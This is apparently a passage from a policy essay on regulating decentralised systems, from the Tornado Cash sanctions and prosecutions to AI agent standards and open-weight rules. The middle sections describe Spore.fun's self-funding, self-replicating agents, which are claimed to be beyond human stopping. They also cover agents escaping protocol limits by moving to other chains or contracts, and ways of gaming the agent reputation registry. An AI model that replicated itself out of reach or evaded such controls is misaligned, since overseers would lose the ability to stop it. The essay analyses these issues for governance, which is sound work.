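The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. It said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. The sanctions covered the addresses of the smart contracts and prohibited Americans from dealing with them. According to Brownworth and colleagues, this was the first time the United States had sanctioned a smart contract that holds users' money without any company taking charge of it.

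Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over the sanctions, and in August 2023 a district court sided with the Treasury. The court treated Tornado Cash as an entity and held that its DAO had an interest in the contracts because the contracts earned it revenue, according to *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The sanctions relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody can take down the Tornado Cash contracts or keep anyone from using them, so the judges held that the contracts were not property.

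The Treasury also pointed to its own regulations, which define property broadly and include "contracts" and "services". The court found that everything in that definition was still something a person could own or have rights in, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. It also found that a smart contract is not a contract in the legal sense, because it involves no agreement between two or more parties, and not a service, because the code is a tool that people use in providing one.

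The court also noted that North Korean hackers, who were among the targets of the sanctions, could still withdraw their money from the pools. The judges called the Treasury's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law.

This ruling protects only contracts that nobody can alter. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes these from contracts that operators can update or disconnect, which sanctions may still reach. Developers who want to avoid sanctions therefore have a reason to give up control, but they then cannot fix mistakes. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

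### How far use fell

The sanctions did not change the contracts' code, and the pools kept accepting deposits and paying withdrawals, but use fell sharply. Brownworth and colleagues collected records of every deposit and withdrawal in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly averages before and after the announcement. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. The market value of TORN fell by about 60% within days.

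Cristodaro and colleagues tracked the mixer on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon blockchains until June 2025. They report that transactions on each fell by more than 90% within a month and the number of first-time users fell about as much. They found no clear rebound after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, although they mention a partial recovery in their abstract.

The two studies give different figures for weekly deposits before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues put the average on Ethereum at more than 3,800, over three times the figure from Brownworth and colleagues. The lower figure fits Cristodaro and colleagues' own data better. They count 201,751 deposits on Ethereum over the whole period of more than five years, a total users would have reached in about a year at 3,800 a week. The higher figure probably describes a busy period.

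They also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ETH and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances dropped at first and then recovered during 2023. In every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ETH, the average balance was higher after the sanctions than before. That comparison somewhat overstates how well the mixer held up, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were still filling.

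Here too, Cristodaro and colleagues' transaction counts support the other study. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ETH in the Ethereum pools in June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of two-thirds. It seems that far fewer people were using Tornado Cash, but that those who did could still hide among many unclaimed deposits.

*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that 487 addresses still deposited 47,057 ETH, then worth about $63 million, between 9 August and 1 October 2022, an average of nearly 97 ETH per address. Not all of these deposits broke the law, because American sanctions mostly bind Americans and companies operating in the United States. Some use would therefore have continued even with perfect compliance.

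*A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that the hacker began moving tens of millions of dollars through the mixer in November 2026. This shows that the contracts still do what the Treasury objected to, but not how well the sanctions worked, because they had ended by then.

### The companies that complied

The drop in use came from people and businesses around the contracts. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. An exchange can do this because the ledger shows that money came out of the mixer, even though it does not show who put it in. A thief who wants ordinary dollars usually has to go through an exchange.

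Cristodaro and colleagues describe further obstacles. Major wallet programs disabled access to the mixer or displayed warnings, and companies that pass users' instructions to the blockchain refused to do so for Tornado Cash. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze about $75,000 of it in the pools. Circle could not alter the Tornado Cash contracts, but it controlled the separate contract that records who holds USDC.

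Use fell almost as sharply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which depend less on American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the same wallets and compliance tools serve all three blockchains. They also think the mixer's damaged reputation put newcomers off more than any technical block. They could not separate these causes with their data, and they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. They also could not see whether people had moved to other ways of hiding money.

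A mixer is unusually sensitive to users leaving. Each withdrawal makes the pool slightly worse at hiding the remaining users, which gives them a reason to leave too. Cristodaro and colleagues compare this to a bank run.

Compliance was patchier among those who add transactions to the ledger. A transaction takes effect only once somebody includes it in a block, a batch of entries added to the ledger. Ethermine, which had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them after the announcement. Ethereum changed its system in September 2022, and specialised companies called builders now assemble most blocks. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders made about 79% of the blocks they studied, and at first many of these builders kept including the mixer's transactions.

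After the district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the leading builders, Titan Builder processed nearly all of the transactions that still went through. It had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since it started that February. The timing suggests that some builders had been waiting to find out whether the sanctions were lawful.

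A refusal by most builders still does not stop a payment. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If willing builders make a share *s* of the blocks, and their turns come at random, the average wait in seconds is

*w* = 12 / *s*

With Titan alone, *s* is 0.106 and the wait is just under two minutes. If willing builders made only 1% of blocks, the wait would be 20 minutes, which a money launderer could easily tolerate. To keep a transaction out altogether, every builder would have to refuse it, and so would everyone who might assemble a block without a builder. Brownworth and colleagues consider the system's dependence on one large builder a weakness, and that seems right as a warning to Ethereum's supporters. But a regulator who persuaded nine builders out of ten achieved little unless the tenth agreed as well.

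Some companies kept including Tornado Cash transactions in blocks, and money does not seem to explain why. Those blocks brought in lower fees than others, and Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the companies were acting on principle. Financial incentives would not necessarily sway such companies, but a court order might.

### The trials of Pertsev and Storm

The incapacitation gap that Hu and Rong see in Tornado Cash did not protect its developers. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began, and in May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judges did not accept that he was powerless to prevent misuse. They said if he had wanted to be able to act against it, he should have built that ability into the software.

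Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him from prison with an electronic tag while he prepared his case. bitbank's *イーサリアム財団、トルネードキャッシュの法的闘争に資金援助*, an undated Japanese news item about a fund for the developers' legal costs, describes his appeal as ongoing.

Storm stood trial in New York in July 2025. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an industry campaign group, sets out both sides. Prosecutors said the service had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and earned Storm and his co-founders over $12 million. They argued that he kept running and promoting it while knowing that criminals were using it. His lawyers replied that Tornado Cash never took custody of anyone's money, that he could not control how people used the contracts, and that he had no agreement with any criminal.

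On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. They gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the argument about unchangeable code persuaded any of them. Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new unlicensed money-transmitting charges against developers of truly decentralised software that never holds users' money.

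Prosecutors nevertheless want to try Storm again on the two unresolved charges. *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (The Block, 2026) reports that the judge set the new trial for 26 April 2027. Storm has asked her to overturn his conviction, arguing that there was not enough evidence for it. She heard arguments in April 2026 and had not ruled by late August. His lawyers cite a recent Supreme Court decision that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its connections.

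Storm also complains of a double standard. The Block reported that, according to court documents, Chainalysis, a company that helped the government trace money for his case, had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

### Suing a group with no leader

Tornado Cash had named founders. In two California cases, courts found somebody to hold responsible even when a group said it consisted only of token holders and code.

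The first concerned bZeroX, a company whose software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a group that became Ooki DAO and told its members that this would protect the project from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, fined the company and both founders $250,000 and sued the DAO in September 2022.

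Ooki DAO had no address for court papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum, where members then discussed the case. Industry groups objected that this was not proper service. In December the judge, William Orrick, held that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association and that Ooki DAO had received notice, but he also told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as token holders.

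Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023 without any opponent having tested the CFTC's case on the facts. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website, and banned it from trading.

The CFTC treated people who had voted with their tokens as members of the association. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. She objected that voting for better safeguards could make someone liable while never voting would not, and that this would discourage people from improving how a DAO behaves.

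In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels, a private investor, sued after losing money on Lido's token, saying that Lido should have registered it as a security. Lido lets people earn rewards by pooling ether that they deposit to help run Ethereum. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the case proceed on the theory that Lido DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for what the business owes.

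Chhabria also found that Samuels had plausibly described three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as partners because they took a meaningful part in running Lido. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint gave too little evidence that it was involved. This was an early ruling, and the judge had to assume that Samuels's account was true. If courts follow it, though, a large investor who helps govern a DAO cannot count on the DAO's lack of legal form for protection.

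Some AI networks also look like associations or partnerships that could be sued. Bittensor's planned system would let large investors and subnet owners cancel proposals, which is much closer to running a business together than to holding a token and hoping the price rises. But two people who download Llama make no joint decisions and share no income, so there is no association or partnership between them to sue.

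### A weakness that nobody can repair

In early December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, urged people to take their money out of Tornado Cash. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that a cryptographic system used by privacy tools like Tornado Cash is vulnerable to attack with today's computers. The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

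The mixer pays anyone whose proof passes its check. If an attacker learned to forge proofs, the contracts would pay out other people's deposits, and nobody could fix the check or close the pools. The developers could at most publish a new mixer and ask users to switch to it.

### What this means for downloaded models

Nobody controls the single set of Tornado Cash pools, whereas each of the many copies of Llama has a holder who can replace or delete it. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning therefore seems a poor fit for a model on a company's server, because the company can keep other people out. A law can also require a holder to delete a copy, as long as somebody can find that holder.

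The pressure that emptied Tornado Cash of users would be much weaker against downloaded models. A mixer needs a shared ledger and other people's money, whereas a model running on a home computer works just as well after everyone else has stopped using it. Sanctions might persuade Hugging Face to remove the model and companies to avoid it, but they would not cause a run like the one Cristodaro and colleagues describe.

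Intermediaries would also have trouble identifying what to refuse. An exchange can recognise money that has passed through the mixer because the ledger records it, but text from a downloaded model usually carries no record of its origin. For the same reason, researchers could not have measured the effect of sanctions on such a model week by week. They could have counted downloads, but not the use of copies people already had.

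Sanctions could damage an AI network that pays its contributors more than they damaged Tornado Cash, because contributors have to sell the tokens they earn to pay for electricity. If exchanges dropped the network's token and its price fell as TORN's did, many contributors would lose money on every job. The Tornado Cash contracts have no such bills, since users pay an Ethereum fee for each transaction. Members of the AI network could still keep any weights they had downloaded.

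The prosecutions are harder to apply to AI. The American case against Storm depended largely on what he did after he could no longer control the contracts, such as promoting the service and earning money from it. Somebody who runs a paid "nudify" app using an open model is in a similar position, but a developer who publishes weights and does nothing more with them is not. The Dutch judges went further, because they blamed Pertsev for releasing something without a means of preventing abuse. That reasoning could make an AI developer responsible for publishing a model at all, because users can remove its safeguards.

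## Spore.fun and Ethereum's draft agent standards: rules enforced by protocol

Tornado Cash runs only when someone sends it an instruction. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose its own actions, could hold money on a blockchain and send such instructions itself. If it also earned enough to pay for its computing, nobody could stop it by cutting off its funding.

Spore.fun is an experiment with agents of this kind. Marvin Tong (2024), in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, presented it as an arena where agents would reproduce "completely free from human intervention". Tong founded Phala, a network that rents out servers with trusted execution environments. His plan for each agent had four steps:

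1. The agent issues its own cryptocurrency token on Pump.fun, a site on the Solana blockchain, and tries to attract buyers.
2. It uses the money to rent a sealed server from Phala.
3. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent creates successors that inherit its traits with random changes.
4. If the agent fails to make money, it deletes itself, and its resources go back into the system.

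Hu and Rong, who had studied the project earlier, wrote in May 2026 that it had produced five generations of agents. The agents keep their own wallet keys, and the random changes affect traits such as how often they post and how they write. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched the agents cannot look inside them, seize their money or stop them.

Other accounts make the agents look less independent. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that holders of a parent agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its two children. An agent also needed buyers for its token, so speculators largely decided which agents reproduced. After six days, the crypto journalist 0xjs counted three agents in two generations, with four more agents on the way. The first agent's token was worth $40 million by then, and 0xjs described it as mainly a hype token.

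The claim that nobody can stop the agents also needs better evidence, since neither Tong nor Hu and Rong describe a failed attempt to do so. Phala advertises its sealed servers as tamper-proof, but a server's owner can still unplug it, which stops the agent unless it has a copy elsewhere. The agents also depended on upstream parties, with Phala providing servers and Pump.fun providing income.

An agent might also earn money by working. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) cites agents that completed freelance projects in animation and architectural design, and one that reportedly made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Once such an agent had saved enough, it could rent another server and install a copy of itself. Some companies already accept cryptocurrency for access to models and computing power.

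### From telling people what to do to limiting what they can do

Hu and Rong use Spore.fun to argue for a different way of governing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary rules work only if somebody can receive an instruction and change the system.
2. Where there is an accountability gap or an incapacitation gap, nobody can do both.
3. Applying ordinary rules to these systems is therefore a category error, which faster courts or wider jurisdiction would not fix.
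4. Governance must instead determine which actions the system can carry out, through the protocols it depends on.

They also see moral advantages in this, because it makes a protocol's designers responsible for the values they build into it and avoids pretending that somebody is obeying a rule when nobody is.

Hu and Rong use a distinction from the philosopher John Searle to explain how such a limit differs from a law. A regulative rule governs something people could do without the rule, while a constitutive rule defines what counts as doing something. A law against knowingly writing cheques on an empty account is regulative. People can break it, and a court can then punish them. The rule that a cheque needs a signature is constitutive. Nobody is fined for leaving a cheque unsigned, because the bank doesn't pay it.

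The computers that run a blockchain check transactions, as a bank would, and ignore any that break the protocol's rules, whoever sent them. Hu and Rong suggest, for example, that a protocol could require agents to present a verifiable identifier before buying computing power.

They support this with Lessig's four forces. In their view, law cannot reach people who hide behind pseudonyms in several countries, and social disapproval has no effect on a program without a social identity. Prices influence an agent only through incentives built into the protocol. That leaves architecture as the only force that acts on the agent directly. The sanctions on Tornado Cash count against this, since they greatly reduced use of the mixer by acting on the companies around it.

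### ERC-8004: an identity for each agent

Hu and Rong illustrate their idea with two draft standards for Ethereum, called ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comments). Programmers propose ERCs so that software written by different people can work together.

In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed three public registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry records feedback from clients. The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who reruns the job.

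Hu and Rong see this as a response to the accountability gap. An unregistered agent cannot build a reputation in the system, and clients cannot find it there, so an agent that wants customers has a reason to register.

However, the register identifies an agent, not a person. Each identity belongs to a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone can create one. The owner can also transfer the identity to somebody else, along with the agent's feedback record.

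The requirements have loosened over time. The first version required all participants to register. A later version, on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page, dropped this for clients but required the agent to authorise a client's feedback in advance. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers in the current version need neither registration nor prior authorisation. The contract blocks reviews only from the agent's owner and authorised operators.

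Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the contracts for the first two registers went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, although the standard was still a draft in October. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base by 13 May. Few belonged to working agents. A valid file listing at least one service existed for 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base.

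The reputation records were worse. Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers as members of coordinated groups of fake accounts, from 59% on BNB Smart Chain to 91% on Base. Removing these reviewers' feedback left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no reviews. The median cost of posting a review on Base was about a quarter of a cent. Across the three blockchains, more than 98% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

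One extreme score can also overturn an agent's average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can change the average to any target *t* by submitting a score of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single score of about −155,000, which the contract would accept, would reduce its average to zero. The standard's design assumed that users would consider only reviewers they had reason to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers did not yet exist.

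Hu and Rong hoped the Validation Registry would let outsiders check the work of agents in sealed processors. Nobody had launched it on the main blockchains by the end of the study, so that part of their proposal had not yet had a real test.

### ERC-8183: one job from posting to payment

The second standard, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), proposes a smart contract that holds a client's money until an evaluator approves the work. Hu and Rong see this as a response to the incapacitation gap, because the contract makes each payment depend on a judgement, whereas Tornado Cash pays anyone with a valid proof.

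A client can also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before or after most steps and can block them. For example, a hook might block a client from funding a job if the worker's reputation is too low.

Suppose one agent hires another for $100 to write letters that appear to come from a bank.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the job |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | The client enters a description and a deadline, and names an evaluator | A hook, if the job has one |
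| Funding | The two sides agree on $100, and the contract takes it from the client | A hook |
| Delivery | The worker records a reference to the finished letters, such as a digital fingerprint | A hook, or an evaluator who rejects the job first |
| Judgement | The evaluator approves or rejects the work | The evaluator, or a hook |
| Payment | Approval sends the worker $100 minus any fees; rejection returns the money to the client | Nothing further |

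If the evaluator misses the deadline, anyone can have the contract return the money to the client.

The client chooses the hook and the evaluator, and can omit the hook and name itself as evaluator. A fraudster who does this can approve the letters and pay for them without breaking any of the protocol's rules, because the contract stores the job description but doesn't check its content. An independent evaluator who objects can reject the job before delivery, but the protocol doesn't require the evaluator to check that early. After delivery, the letters already exist, so the evaluator can only withhold payment. If the worker has already sent the letters to the fraudster, the fraudster keeps them and gets the money back.

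Whoever runs the contract could set stricter rules. In the sample code that Crapis and colleagues published, an administrator keeps a list of permitted hooks. The list cannot exclude jobs without a hook, but the administrator can replace the contract's code with a version that accepts only jobs with an approved hook. A court could therefore order the administrator to block forbidden jobs, which it could not do with the developers of Tornado Cash.

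ERC-8183 was still marked as a draft on 24 November 2026. In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant welcomed what they believed was the first deployment in real use. Critics there objected that the proposal was ordinary escrow and not specific to AI, since the contract treats human and AI users alike.

### Somebody has to judge the work

An operator of a similar system wrote in the same discussion that the evaluator was the hardest part to build. A program can check some tasks exactly, but research and creative work require judgement.

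Sun and colleagues first tested the ERC-8183 contract on a task with an exact answer, calculating a document's digital fingerprint. They ran the contract on their own computers and staged cases in which the evaluator approved wrong answers, rejected right ones or failed to respond. The contract paid for all 12 incorrect results and only 8 of 16 correct ones. With a program that checked each answer before approving it, the contract paid for none of the incorrect results. When the researchers also let the worker run this check, the contract paid for all 16 correct results. These tests show what the contract allows but don't measure how often real evaluators fail.

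They then asked language models to judge answers to 120 requests. People had already rated 72 of the answers as poor and 48 as acceptable. The smallest of three Qwen models approved 57 of the poor answers. The largest approved only 19 of them, but it also did not approve 19 of the acceptable ones. When the researchers passed the judgements to the escrow contract, it carried out all of them, including the wrong ones.

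Adding evaluators doesn't necessarily help. Two models that both had to agree approved 17 poor answers. When the researchers added a third and let the majority decide, the number rose to 34. Models can also make the same mistakes because they share training data or tools. If *n* evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, the number of independent evaluators they are worth is

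*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two independent ones.

These experiments tested whether the work was good, not whether anyone should have done it. A client who ordered a letter from a fake bank would be pleased if it were well written, but a real bank would reject it. A protocol that lets the client choose the evaluator can protect the client from bad work without protecting the letter's victims.

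### Agents that go elsewhere

An agent blocked from paying through one escrow contract could use another or send cryptocurrency directly. It could also use x402, which *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes as a protocol that lets software pay for services over the web without an ordinary account. Ethereum's own rules do not require anyone to use ERC-8004 or ERC-8183, so its computers would process these payments as usual.

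Spore.fun's agents had little need for either standard. They operated on Solana and funded themselves by selling their own tokens, so they did not need a reputation as contractors or a safe way to collect payment for jobs. The two standards Hu and Rong discuss therefore do not cover their main example of an agent beyond ordinary rules.

An agent that does use the standards can move to a blockchain with looser rules. Hu and Rong call this enforcement migration and count it among the main risks of their approach. ERC-8004 allows an agent registered on one blockchain to work on others. Agents declare the links between their own identities, and nobody verifies these claims. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between agents' scores on different blockchains, so a bad record on one blockchain may not carry over to another.

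The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would let an agent link its identities so that a penalty on one blockchain counted on all of them. It would also stop the agent from escaping the penalty by removing the link. But an agent that expected a penalty could presumably just not make the link.

How much an agent loses by leaving depends on how hard a reputation is to earn. An agent with years of genuine reviews would lose something valuable, but reviews are currently so easy to fake that it could buy a hundred new ones on Base for about 27 cents.

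Lessig's argument about open code also applies to Ethereum, though less directly than to web browsers. Anyone can edit a copy of Ethereum's software, but the other computers on the network will reject transactions that break the shared rules, so one person cannot remove such a rule as easily as they could remove a government module from a browser. A large group can still leave together and run a changed copy, and a single agent can avoid an optional contract by not using it.

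### Does the law still do the work?

Hu and Rong accept that protocols cannot govern by themselves, because institutions must get the makers of sealed processors and the designers of blockchains to include the limits. They describe this as moving policy upstream, from the people who use agents to the people who build what agents run on. They answer the objection that agents can leave by arguing that these builders are few and identifiable, so a government can reach them more easily than it can reach many anonymous users.

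This reply is convincing for processors, which only a few companies design and make. It is less convincing for protocols, since a competent programmer can write another escrow contract and put it on a blockchain for a small fee. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, one participant compared the proposal with two existing alternatives.

The case of Tornado Cash showed that timing also matters. Hu and Rong acknowledge that a protocol's limits must be in place before the system exists. At that stage, its designers know least about how people will use it.

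Hu and Rong also argue that a limit in a protocol differs from an ordinary law because it acts on the agent without threatening anyone. That is true for the agent and its users, but the chip maker faces an ordinary legal rule, like the one that required American telephone companies to build networks the police could tap. That rule depends on the same conditions that Hu and Rong say decentralised AI does not meet, and their proposal can work because chip makers still meet them.

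Without such a law, a company will include a limit only when it suits the company, as Nvidia did with its restriction on mining.

### Who may write the rules

Hu and Rong worry that the people who control chips and protocols are often less accountable to the public than regulators are. They set four conditions for using that control.

The limits first need legitimacy, which means somebody with proper authority has to approve them. Building codes can require fire exits because elected governments have authorised them to, but no parliament has approved a typical blockchain protocol. Token holders could vote, but the rich would have the most votes, few people take part, and people without tokens have no say. A programmer in the *ERC-8183* discussion was also concerned that the process for approving Ethereum standards can make one organisation's design look like neutral public infrastructure.

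The second condition is contestability, which means that people can challenge and change a rule, for example through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date. Transparency requires the designers to publish the code and also explain the rules and their drawbacks in plain language. The last condition, non-domination, comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit and means that nobody should hold arbitrary power over others.

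The sample contract for ERC-8183 shows how these conditions can conflict. The administrator can replace the code to correct a mistake, which helps with contestability, but can also raise the fees to 100% of a payment. The contract applies the fee in force when the evaluator approves the work, so a worker could finish a job properly and receive nothing. Removing the administrator would prevent this, but then nobody could repair a fault, as is now the case with Tornado Cash.

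Hu and Rong concede that no existing proposal meets all four conditions. They expect that protocols will have to operate within other institutions that can authorise, explain and revise the rules.

### Companies that AI runs and people own

Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would instead restore a party that the law can address. In 2026 they proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which Hu and Rong describe as a company that AI systems would run and people would own. The proposal responds to the difficulty of telling AIs apart when, in the three scholars' words, they "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". A court could hold the company responsible without working out which copy of a model had acted.

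Hu and Rong think A-corps would help close the accountability gap but not the incapacitation gap. A fine on the owners does not stop an agent that runs an open-weight model in a sealed processor. The owners might also take the blame for a system they could not control.

That second objection seems weaker if the owners know in advance that they are liable, because they would then have good reason not to own an agent they could not stop. The Dutch judges expected similar foresight from Pertsev when they said he should have built in a way to act against misuse.

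People who launch agents under pseudonyms would be harder to reach, because they could choose not to form a company. Other businesses might pressure them by refusing to deal with agents that don't belong to a company. A hook in ERC-8183 could check for this before a client funds a job, but in the standard's basic form the hook would be optional for the client.

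## The 2026 dispute over open weights: placing legal duties on those who can be reached

An A-corp would give the law a new party to address. Most of the rules that governments adopted or debated in 2026 rely instead on existing companies that develop, host, rent out or use AI models. How much such a company can do depends on whether it still holds the weights, as an American order in June clearly showed.

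### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so American customers lost access too.

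The government believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, usually about particular customers. This letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world. It also relied on a doubtful definition of an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights,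 as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

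Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own machines. Neither Commerce nor Z.ai could have withdrawn downloaded copies by sending a letter.

### Where the law can still attach

Publishing the weights removes the single point that made the June order so effective, but it leaves several parties whom a government can instruct.

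| Party | An actual or proposed rule | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks | Changes that users make later |
| Hosting site | Under a new British offence, a site that unknowingly stores an abuse-image model must remove it promptly once it finds out | Copies on other sites and private disks |
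| Cloud provider | The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let Commerce regulate remote use of controlled items | People who own their hardware |
| Business user | US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models | Criminals, who would ignore the ban |
| Individual | The same British offence covers people who possess such a model | Anyone the police cannot find |

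Unlike the developer, a host or cloud company can still act after a model is released. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with abuse. That is true of a nudify app or a rented server, but it doesn't help when someone runs a model on their own laptop.

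### Publication as a way out of export control

American export rules do not cover technology or software that its owner has published so that anyone can get it and pass it on. The Harvard Law Review notes that this exception reflects free-speech values. Oddly, a company may therefore need a licence to email its secret AI weights to one engineer in Toronto, but it needs none for weights it has already published.

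The Biden administration kept the exception when it wrote the first export controls on weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Just Security notes that the rule explicitly covered only closed models. The Commerce Department said the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Each more powerful open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

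The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, published weights remained outside the rule's scope. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China's support for open models exploits the lack of any American legal tool for regulating them.

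### Who has duties in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and architecture, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that excludes companies with more than a set number of users does not qualify for the exemption, so Llama's licence would not qualify.

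The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

That threshold can miss important open models. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. Even if the chips had run at that speed throughout, the total would be

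2.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This figure is just under the threshold, but it leaves out any computing OpenAI used to prepare the training data, which can also count toward the total. A model below the threshold is treated as a systemic risk only if the Commission designates it as one.

People who modify a model rarely take on legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier counts as a developer only if the changes took more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Someone who removes a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars uses far less computing than that.

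The American state laws set a still higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is over ten times the upper figure for gpt-oss-120b and about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The heaviest duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law makes no exception for models with published weights.

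New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and, from January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These laws therefore cover companies such as Meta and OpenAI, but not hobbyists who alter a model or a small firm that publishes one.

The California and New York laws mainly require a company to write down its precautions and follow them. Neither explicitly requires safeguards to survive fine-tuning, which TamperBench showed can weaken them.

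### Kimi K3 and the argument in Washington

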